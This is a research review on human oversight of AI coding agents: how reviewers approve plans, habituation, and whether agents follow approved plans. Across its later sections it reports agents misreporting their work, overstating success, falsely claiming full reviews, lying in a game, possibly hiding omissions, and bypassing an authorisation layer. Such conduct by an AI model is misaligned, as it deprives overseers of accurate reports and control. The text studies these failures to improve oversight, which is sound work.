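Participants were more willing to let an agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they didn't do significantly better on the quiz. They also didn't rate their understanding of what the plan would change, or why, significantly higher. But when asked to compare the two tools directly, 15 of 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

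Felder and colleagues interpret the greater willingness as a reasonable response to a better plan. They call it "justified delegation" when a reviewer approves a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence, rather than out of general trust in the agent. The reviewer must be able to judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, but doesn't need to understand the whole codebase.

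The quiz could easily have missed a real improvement, because it had only three questions, answered from memory by 16 people. Two of the questions were about the repository's structure, which Waypoint wasn't designed to teach, and only the third was about the accepted plan. Participants had also put more corrections and tests into the Waypoint plans, which is a good reason to be more willing to approve them.

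The worrying interpretation is that labelled evidence and neat criteria make people feel they have checked a plan without having checked it. Participants also rated their trust in the tool higher, which is closer to the general trust that justified delegation is supposed to replace. The agent also writes the labels, so if it misreads a file, it may label a false assumption as something it saw in the repository. The reviewer will discover the error only by following the link and reading the code.

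*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of rise in confidence. The controlled study tested how well people check the answers of an agent that searches the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. For four answers, they used an ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and marks showing whether the agent had met each requirement.

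The participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary record and 37 with the list, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the list, compared with 3.64 without it. The marks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. One participant accepted results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The list didn't make people noticeably better at spotting wrong answers, but those who spotted one did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

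More information doesn't always raise developers' trust in an agent. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave eight developers a map of a project's parts that updated as the agent changed the code, and gave another eight only the chat. Scores on the main comprehension test were similar, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16, and every developer's code passed the tests. Trust in the agent was slightly lower with the map (17 out of 20, compared with 18). Even so, all eight developers with the map admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

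One possible explanation is that a map shows where something changed, whereas a tick or an evidence label suggests that the change is right. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. In the map study, for example, participants didn't know about the other version, so they couldn't favour the new tool over the old one. If the explanation is correct, Waypoint's labels are more likely than its comment boxes to raise confidence.

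Deciding between the two interpretations would require knowing which plans deserved approval. Felder and colleagues recorded what reviewers asked for, but they didn't plant known faults in the plans or check which existing faults reviewers missed. A participant who made five good comments and approved a plan with a serious fault would look the same in these counts as one who made five good comments and missed nothing.

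## Do reviewers find the faults that matter?

To find out which faults reviewers miss, researchers have to know what is wrong with each plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had this information in *Plan-Then-Execute* because they rated every plan in their experiment for quality. They also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

### Faulty plans that looked fine

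The 248 participants, recruited online, each did six everyday tasks in a simulation with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried out one action for each main step. Before it acted, 121 participants could reword, add, delete or split steps, while the others could not change the plan. About half of each group could correct the assistant's actions one by one.

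The researchers chose three tasks for which the model had written a faulty plan and three for which its plan was good, without planting any errors themselves. The currency plan had the clearest fault. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in a single step, so the assistant would carry out only one. The tutorial had explained that each step can hold only one action, and participants who could edit had a button for splitting the step.

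In this table, a judgement is correct if the participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other plan. The ranges show the results for participants with and without control over the assistant's actions.

| Task | Quality of original plan (1 to 5) | Correct judgements, no editing | Correct judgements, with editing | Average quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–20% | 13–27% | 2.3–2.4 |
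| Pay a credit card | 3 | 11–21% | 17–20% | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 3–10% | 7–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94–97% | 80–90% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 82–90% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 75–85% | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted faulty plans as often as good ones, 87 percent of the time.

He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does. Editing did make them less confident in the plans, and they found the work more demanding and frustrating, but they were no better at judging which plans to trust. Most of them (104 of 121) edited at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly but made the good plans worse on average. For the alarm plan, the share of correct results fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. Some of the harm probably came from editing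 a rigid format by hand. A coding agent that receives a comment can fit the change into the rest of the plan or point out that it is unnecessary.

The researchers think people trusted the faulty plans because they were plausible. The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A reader can compare a plan with the request from the text alone, but the problem with the currency plan was how the assistant would carry it out. Similarly, a reviewer would need to know how Karakeep's search works to notice that the plan for its recoverable delete overlooked search.

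The scoring is harsh in places. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but the assistant got the right result 78 percent of the time with no human involvement, so trusting the plan was reasonable. The Japan plan got the top rating, but the assistant succeeded only 6 percent of the time because it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked without editing. Even so, 80 to 89 percent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

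These were everyday tasks with an old model, and the only real money that depended on the plans was a bonus of five pence for each good one. A developer reviewing a plan for their own project knows far more about it, and today's agents make fewer elementary mistakes. But people may check less carefully if they rarely find a fault, so reviewers of better plans may not catch a larger share of the remaining faults.

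### What an approval rate can't show

Companies usually know how many plans their developers approve, but not how many of those plans were good. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira. The paper's system, HULA, reads a Jira task, finds the files to change and writes a plan. Before HULA generates any code, an engineer can edit the plan, or add instructions and have HULA rewrite it.

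Over two months in 2024, engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks. It produced plans for 527, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82 percent. HULA then generated code for 376 tasks, but engineers opened pull requests for only 95 of them, and 56 were merged. So about 13 percent of the approved plans led to merged code.

The low final figure doesn't show that engineers approved bad plans. HULA used GPT-4, which could have written poor code from a good plan. Nor does the 82 percent show that the plans were good. Suppose two teams each review 100 plans (the numbers are invented):

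| | Good plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that reads carefully | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82% |
| Team that approves without reading | 41 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 82% |

The approval rate is *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*, where *g* is the share of plans that are good, *a* is how often reviewers approve a good plan and *b* is how often they approve a faulty one. Only *b* measures how often faulty plans get past the reviewers, and it can't be calculated from the approval rate without knowing *g* and *a*. The second team is much like the participants who trusted good and faulty plans equally often.

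HULA's approvals are especially hard to interpret because engineers had to approve a plan before they could see any code. They could easily discard the code afterward, so it made sense to approve a doubtful plan just to see the code it produced. Some approved plans may also have been good because the engineer had already corrected them. Stopping at the planning stage counted as not approving the plan, whatever the reason.

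In a survey, 41 percent of 109 users agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36 percent agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the work. All of them had approved at least one plan, because the survey invited only users who had reached the coding stage. These figures can't be subtracted from the 82 percent, because they count users rather than plans and group people who disagreed with those who were neutral. But they suggest that users often approved plans they didn't fully agree with.

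Even a careful reader may prefer the less helpful plan. Felder and colleagues cite *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that people do not reliably prefer the plans that help them carry out a task.

### How developers save effort

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

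Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only glanced at it. The researchers suspect this is partly because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. When something went wrong midway, one developer found it easier to stop and start again with a better prompt than to get the agent back on track.

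They paid much more attention to reviewing the result, but they took shortcuts there too. Five of the 17 treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the code partly by how good the plan seemed. Some of the developers interviewed for Waypoint instead skimmed plans because they expected to check the code. Either shortcut is reasonable if the other check is thorough, but a developer who takes both may approve a faulty plan because they expect to check the code later, and then accept the code because the plan looked good.

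Developers have good reason to save effort. Felder and colleagues cite *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the considerable effort developers put into checking and repairing generated code, and an earlier study in which checking took up 22.4 percent of session time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) suggests why AI help can be tiring. In that study, AI assistance increased people's workload when they tried to understand code, regardless of code size or experience. They still had to understand the code themselves, and then compare the AI's output with their own understanding. Those who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but the extra effort of using it was no smaller for them.

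A plan's reviewer similarly has to understand the relevant part of the project and check the agent's description of it. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described having to read the results line by line because "I'm accountable for it".

Each correction can add to the reviewer's work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues in an interview that every time the agent fixes something, "you have to review it again", because it may also have changed something else. Comparing versions of a plan reduces the rereading, but it draws attention to the lines that changed. If the reviewer missed a fault in the first round and the agent didn't change that step, the comparison won't highlight it.

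### More approvals, fewer comments

If checking is tiring and usually turns up nothing, people may do less of it over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in reviews of pull requests written by coding agents. They studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests in popular open-source projects.

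In the earlier half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate was 30.1 percent, and in the later half it was 36.8 percent. The researchers also divided each person's reviews into tenths and combined the results:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

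The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later period, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which people check less after a run of good experiences, fits this pattern best. The size of a typical pull request barely changed, so the later ones weren't simply shorter. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, which suggests reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

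That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviewers who ask for changes normally have to explain what is wrong, but those who approve may have nothing to add, so more approvals would tend to bring fewer comments even if everyone read just as carefully. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that it improved. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, so that more of the results deserved approval.

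The median time between a pull request's appearance and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this mostly reflects how long requests waited, not how long anyone spent reading them. The study also covers finished code rather than plans, and reviewers in these projects still approved that code less than half the time. Reviewers may get used to approving plans faster, since a plan changes nothing by itself, but a plan is also shorter, so reading it carefully takes less effort.

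### Approving code without getting to know it

Reviewers find subtler problems in code they know, and developers used to get to know a project partly by writing it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes the code instead, by having 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

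The students didn't know that they would then have to answer 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Some questions were about which functions it contained, and others were about what would happen if a certain line changed. The students with the agent had finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions, which is a large difference by the usual convention.

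Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because their starting code worked better, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that.

Understanding also varied with how the students reviewed the agent's edits. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78 percent of the questions correctly on average, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62 percent. But the groups were small, and the file-by-file reviewers had scored higher on a web programming test before they started. Even they averaged less than the students who wrote the code themselves.

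The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. Some saw no need to review its changes because they could see that the web page worked. One rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

The students never reviewed a plan, and Balepur and colleagues leave open whether plan mode would help. A developer who reads and corrects a plan might understand the resulting code better than one who only accepts edits. But if plan review doesn't replace what people learn by writing code, developers become a little less able to judge plans with each feature they delegate. A study of a small game built in under an hour can't measure how quickly that would happen in a project someone has worked on for years.

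### Directing the reviewer's attention

Tools can try to direct reviewers' limited attention to the parts of a plan where a mistake would matter most, for example by showing the agent's assumptions prominently, as Waypoint does. In the closest test, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a list of assumptions did not improve people's judgments of answers. The list also included the agent's ticks, so the effect of the assumptions alone is still unknown.

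Other research that Felder and colleagues cite suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right, while links to sources can help them judge when to rely on it. An assumption with a link to the relevant file is therefore more useful than one with a persuasive paragraph about why it is safe, provided the reviewer opens the link. Neither helps with an assumption the agent hasn't identified. The model that put two transactions in one step, for example, is unlikely to have listed "one step can perform two actions" as something to check.

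Plans could also hide routine detail. *Plan-Then-Execute* reports that some participants complained the plans were too detailed, and it suggests letting people expand the details they want. Waypoint's collapsed blocks do something similar, but its trial didn't test them separately. An experiment would need faults in both the visible and the hidden parts of a plan, because a shorter plan could help people find the visible faults but miss the hidden ones.

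A tool can also ask for fewer confirmations so that each one gets more thought. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that reserves human effort for a few explicit, consequential decisions. This could prevent the habit of pressing Enter that one of Waypoint's interviewees described. The pull request figures are consistent with that idea but don't test it, because nobody varied how many requests each reviewer received.

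Asking for fewer confirmations only makes sense if the remaining ones cover the right decisions. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends approvals for actions that can't be cleanly undone. Some developers already do something like this. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and another who was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. In the bookmark plan, the database change and the permanent delete button would deserve a slow reading, while reviewers could wait to judge the layout of the Trash page until they can see it.

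High stakes don't guarantee careful reading, though. People in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* among the riskiest, yet most participants in the experiment still trusted those plans. The stakes were simulated, and the experiment can't show whether risk made people more careful, because every high-risk task had a faulty plan and every low-risk task had a good one. A tool that ranks steps by risk could also get the ranking wrong. The search problem, for example, was in the step that hides deleted bookmarks from the list views, and that step looks harmless.

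Tests give reviewers something more concrete to judge than a description. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who checked generated code using generated tests reported significantly less mental load than people who worked without them. They had fewer suggestions to evaluate, and the tests gave them specific examples to reason about. A plan can help in the same way by including acceptance criteria such as "a search returns no deleted bookmarks". The reviewer can decide whether they want that behavior without knowing how the search index works, but someone still has to think of including a criterion for search.

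To counter habituation, Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates change over time, and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. They didn't test these measures. A long run of approvals could come from a careless reviewer or from an agent doing good work. A team could tell the difference by occasionally putting a known fault into a plan and seeing whether the reviewer comments on it. Someone would need to remove the fault before the agent starts.

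## Does the agent do what the approved plan says?

Even if a reviewer finds every fault in a plan, the agent may not follow it. In the Waypoint trial, agents broke nine of the 51 commitments that reviewers had put into accepted plans. In an interview with Felder and colleagues, one developer warned that even a very tight plan "does not mean the output will match your expectations".

An agent can depart from an approved plan because the plan is only part of the model's input, and the model chooses each action based on all of that input. After an hour of work, the input also contains file contents, test output and error messages, and the approved step is one passage among many. Unless someone adds a check, nothing compares an edit with the step it should carry out.

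Conditions also change once work begins. If the agent discovers that Karakeep's search index can't filter on a deletion date, it can't carry out the approved step and has to stop or improvise. Using one model to plan and another to act can make this worse. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined failed runs of such systems and found that the planner and the actor repeatedly disagreed about the current state of the task. They disagreed more when the gap in ability between them was larger, which is a concern for developers who use a strong model to write the plan and a cheaper one to carry it out.

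Felder and colleagues draw on Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people used office machines. In Suchman's account, a plan is a resource that people interpret as they act, not a script that determines what they do. Some departures from an approved plan are therefore a normal part of doing the work well. But the reviewer needs to know about the important ones, and can usually learn about them only from the agent's own report.

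### How closely agents follow a plan

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. Felder and colleagues cite the study for 16,991 agent runs, and the version published in October covers 21,120. The researchers ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

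1. Navigate to the relevant files and read them.
2. Reproduce the bug with a new test that fails.
3. Patch the code.
4. Validate the patch by running that test and writing others.

Software assigned each action to a phase, and each run received three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at least once. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three, so a low score on one lowers it even if the other two are perfect.

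In one run that did not fix the bug, the agent read the code, edited it and submitted the result without any tests. It scored 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall (the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1). In another such run, the agent wrote its test before looking at the relevant files. It covered every phase but scored 0.75 for order and about 0.91 overall.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which lowers fidelity even though it is good practice. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did unplanned kinds of work but skipped phases or did them out of order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

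To keep the plan from getting lost in a long transcript, Liu and colleagues also tried repeating it every five steps. All four models then solved more problems, but compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. These are the scores with the reminders, first for solved and then for unsolved problems:

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
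| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

With four phases, a coverage of 0.75 means that the agent left out one phase per run on average.

### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

All four models solved fewer problems when the researchers removed the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through much the same phases without being told to. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

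The poor plans in this study were standard plans with one phase missing, and they generally led to worse results than having no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small usually wrote a reproducing test, and GPT-5 mini sometimes did. Both did so less often when the plan left out the reproduction phase and listed only the other three, as if they had been told to skip it. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relies on that phase to catch and fix bad patches. A reviewer who deletes a testing step to shorten a plan could have the same effect.

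Formatting errors explain part of the result. In 349 of DeepSeek-R1's runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, and the repeated errors eventually ended the run. It is unclear why a shorter plan would cause these errors, but they have little to do with the quality of the plan's advice.

Following the standard plan wasn't always best either. Each model solved 11 to 34 problems without a plan that it had failed with one, although repeated runs suggest that about two-thirds of these were due to chance. In the rest, the plan led the model to write a test to reproduce the problem, but the test was wrong and the model kept changing its patch to pass it.

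On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13 percent lower on average, but this figure comes from only 31 problems. The four models are also well behind today's best. The broad phases are a larger problem for plan review. Any edit to the application's code counts as patching, so an agent could get a perfect score while ignoring all of the reviewer's comments.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, came closer to plan mode by having three models write a plan for each task before starting it. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out all the steps in order, ignoring extra actions in between. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed its plan this way in 25 percent of runs, Qwen3.6 in 24 percent and Gemma-4 in 12 percent. The rates ranged from 13 to 26 percent for plans of four or five steps, and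 from 4 to 16 percent for six or seven.

A single missing step fails the whole run, so these low scores are compatible with agents doing most of what they planned. For example, an agent that carried out each step with probability 0.75, independently of the others, would complete a five-step plan 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵) and a seven-step plan 13 percent of the time.

The checking software was also unreliable. On a sample of simulated household tasks, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. People evidently find it hard to judge whether an action carries out a step written in ordinary prose, which is a good reason to put more exact conditions in a plan.

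Oota and colleagues also tried enforcing the plan by having software assign the work. In the version that did best on SWE-bench, a coordinator split each task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. DeepSeek-V4 solved 44 percent of the problems this way, compared with 36 percent when it only had the plan in its input. This setup changed more than how closely the model followed the plan, so better compliance doesn't explain the whole gain.

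Comments that become part of a plan resemble the standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check whether agents' commits followed such instructions, drawing on 6,541 commits from 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. If an agent keeps ignoring the same request, the developer probably needs an automatic check more than a clearer comment.

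Agents are much more consistent when they act immediately. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and compared each decision they stated with the move they then made. When the decision was read from an explicit label, it differed from the move in only 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases. When software guessed the decision from the model's free-text reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 22 and 26 percent for two of the models. So a vague statement of intent can make an agent look less faithful than it is. A poker move immediately follows the decision, whereas a coding agent may reach a step of its plan long after writing the plan.

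### Misunderstanding, drift and omission

Suppose the approved plan contains the step "Take deleted bookmarks out of search", but they still appear in the suggestions under the search box. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent misunderstood. It took "search" to mean the results page, while the reviewer meant every kind of search.
- The agent drifted. It understood the step but lost track of it, or switched to an easier approach when something went wrong.
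- The plan omitted something. The agent intended from the start to leave the suggestions alone, and wrote a plan that didn't reveal this.

The diff could be identical in all three cases, but inline comments help with them to very different degrees.

Comments on a plan address misunderstanding directly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions in which developers objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27 percent of these episodes, and in 44 percent of those misreadings the request had left out something important. One agent took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages. If a plan had mentioned infinite scrolling, the developer could have corrected it before the agent wrote any code.

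Comments make drift easier to detect, because they give the reviewer specific requests to check the result against, but they can't prevent it. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers complained about in the chat. In 38 percent of these episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, usually because it failed to follow an instruction. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. In 10 percent of episodes, the agent went beyond the scope of the request. An episode could have more than one label, and these percentages are shares of complaints, not failure rates for approved plans.

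If a plan omits a change, the reviewer has no passage to select for a comment. They can ask "Will you change anything else?", but the answer comes from the same agent. Research on whether agents misstate what they will do uses settings quite unlike plan review. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents declare their next move in a game where they could attack one another. Without permission to lie, 44 percent of the declarations were false, and with permission 65 percent were. The game gives agents a reason to mislead their opponents, and comparing declarations with moves doesn't show whether an agent lied or changed its mind.

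The SPADE-Bench benchmark compares agents' declared plans with the tool calls that follow, but it puts agents under artificial pressure and simulates the tools, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). None of these studies shows a coding agent deliberately leaving something out of a plan that a developer then approved, but they don't rule it out. Training that rewards agents for winning approval could make such omissions more likely.

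### Turning the plan into a record

Reviewers can detect drift more easily if the plan specifies how to check each commitment and the agent records the result. For the search request, the finished record might look like this (the content is invented):

```
CRITERION C2: A search returns no deleted bookmarks.
  Origin:    reviewer's first comment, round 1
  Command:   run the "search-trash" tests
  Expected:  6 tests pass, none skipped
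  Result:    6 passed, 0 skipped, on the final version
  Evidence:  [link to the full output]

DEPARTURE 1, from step 3
  Planned:   filter on the deletion date in the search index
  Done:      remove the entry, add it back on restore
  Reason:    the index cannot filter on this date
  Approval:  given in round 3, before the change
```

A criterion the agent can check names both a command and an expected result, as in Waypoint. A criterion like "Search works" leaves the agent to decide what counts as working. The number of tests run also matters, because a test command can finish without errors even if it skipped the only relevant test.

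The evidence for each criterion has to come from the final version of the code, since an agent may pass the tests and then edit the same file again. One participant in the Waypoint trial wanted each tick to come "with a justification, in what way it thinks it verified that".

The list of departures comes next, and it should include anything the agent left out or didn't check. Agents don't reliably volunteer this information. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much readers could learn about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7 percent of the questions, but those with only the agents' reports could answer 52.0 percent. The agents answered 93.6 percent when asked, so asking directly for departures should reveal many of them. Rewriting the reports at the same length, using the full record, improved the readers'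 score by only about eight points, so a separate list is probably better than a more polished summary.

The agent should raise some departures from the plan before its final report. Felder and colleagues recommend renewed approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If the search index can't filter by date, the agent should stop and propose an alternative, because the reviewer approved the step assuming it could. If a file has a different name from the one in the plan, the agent can note this and continue. Stopping for every small change would bring back the constant confirmation requests that people learn to dismiss. It also makes sense for the agent to test doubtful assumptions before writing code that depends on them.

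### The agent's account and an independent check

A record like this can still be wrong, because the agent fills it in. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated the agent's success. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment.

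Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and used tool records to check which files the agents had opened. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen no distinctive line from at least one file. The final report was misleading in 80 percent of those runs, because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The same problem could arise if an agent could itself tick off a criterion such as "the agent has checked every place that reads the bookmarks table."

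Software that the agent can't modify can check the work without relying on the agent's report. It can rerun each command in a fresh copy of the project, save the output, and flag any changed files that the plan didn't name. But if the agent wrote the tests, rerunning them confirms only that they pass. For the most important criteria, someone else should write the tests, or at least read them.

Much of this checking could be automated. To check standing instructions, Voria and colleagues had a model write several scripts for each one, and kept a script only if it passed enough test cases and a separately written script supported it. A review tool could prepare checks for comments in the same way before the agent starts work.

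A second model can also compare the agent's report with the log of its actions. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, looks for the kinds of false claim they had found in earlier reports. On 419 reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

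Comparing a report with the log can expose a false claim about work that was in the plan. To catch an omission, someone also has to look for actions that appear in neither the plan nor the report. The diff shows unplanned edits to the repository, but an agent can also run commands, send data elsewhere or change a running service without altering the code. Someone needs a log that the agent can't edit to detect those actions, and has to limit the agent's access to prevent them.

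## When is it better to comment on the diff than on the plan?

Commenting on the diff is better when the agent has carried out a sound decision badly, and commenting on the plan is better when the decision itself is wrong. A plan is short and easy to change, but it only predicts what the agent will do. The diff shows what the agent changed, but it may be too long to read closely, and a lot of code may already depend on a wrong decision.

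Correcting a mistake after the code is written can take little time or money. In the Waypoint trial, an agent working from an ordinary plan took an average of 15 minutes and $3.29 to build a feature, so a developer can often throw the code away and start again. The larger burden usually falls on the reviewer, who has to read a second diff. Some mistakes also do damage that correcting the code can't undo, such as when a faulty job has already deleted users' data.

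### A wrong rule and a missing filter

Suppose a company runs Karakeep for its customers and has promised to keep deleted bookmarks in the trash for 90 days. The agent doesn't know this, and its plan includes the step "Empty the trash automatically after 30 days." The reviewer selects "30 days", writes "90 days, as we promise on the help page", and the agent changes one line.

The same mistake is much harder to see in the diff, where it might look like this (the code is invented and simplified):

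```
+ TRASH_LIFETIME = 2_592_000    // seconds
+ test: "removes bookmarks older than TRASH_LIFETIME"
+ text on page: "We empty the trash every month."
```

The reviewer has to work out that 2,592,000 seconds is 30 days. The test passes because the agent wrote it for the same rule, and the diff matches the approved plan. If the company releases the feature, nothing goes wrong for 30 days. Then the job starts deleting bookmarks that customers still expect to be able to restore.

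Suppose the plan includes the step "Leave deleted bookmarks out of every view, search and export." The rule is right, so the reviewer has nothing to correct. But the agent has to apply it everywhere the program reads bookmarks, and one participant in the Waypoint trial worried about 83 such places. If an agent had a 0.99 probability of getting each place right, independently of the others, it would get all 83 right only about 43 percent of the time (0.99⁸³). Nobody can tell from the plan which place the agent will miss.

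The diff doesn't show the missed place either, because the agent changed nothing there. The reviewer can find it by searching the repository for every query that reads the bookmarks table and comparing the results with the diff:

| File | Which bookmarks the query returns | In the diff? |
|---|---|---|
| `lists.ts` | Those in this list with no deletion date | Yes |
| `tags.ts` | Those with this tag and no deletion date | Yes |
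| `export.ts` | All of this user's bookmarks | No |

The reviewer has no changed line in `export.ts` to comment on, so they might select the new filter in `lists.ts` and write: "The export needs this too. Check every other query on this table and list the ones you leave alone." Problems like this are common enough that Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, place some of the hardest work in code review "outside the changed lines". They work for CodeRabbit, which sells automated review.

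A diff can also show that the agent has ignored a convention nobody thought to put in the plan. In freeCodeCamp's *How to unblock AI PR review bottleneck*, an engineer describes an agent that called database functions directly, bypassing the layer where the team keeps its authorisation rules. The code worked, and the tests passed because the agent had written them for the new structure. Maintainers often object to code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They could ask for changes if the code failed at its main task, broke something else or was of poor quality.

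A reviewer who is about to make the same comment on a third file in the diff has probably found one bad decision rather than three separate mistakes. It may then be better to correct the plan and have the agent redo the work.

### From a line comment to an edit

Google automated part of this process before coding agents were common. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Froemmgen et al., 2024) describes a model that took a reviewer's comment and the surrounding code and proposed an edit, which the code's author could apply or ignore. In a later version, the reviewer also saw the proposed edit during the review. Code authors at Google resolved 7.5 percent of all reviewers' comments by applying the model's edits.

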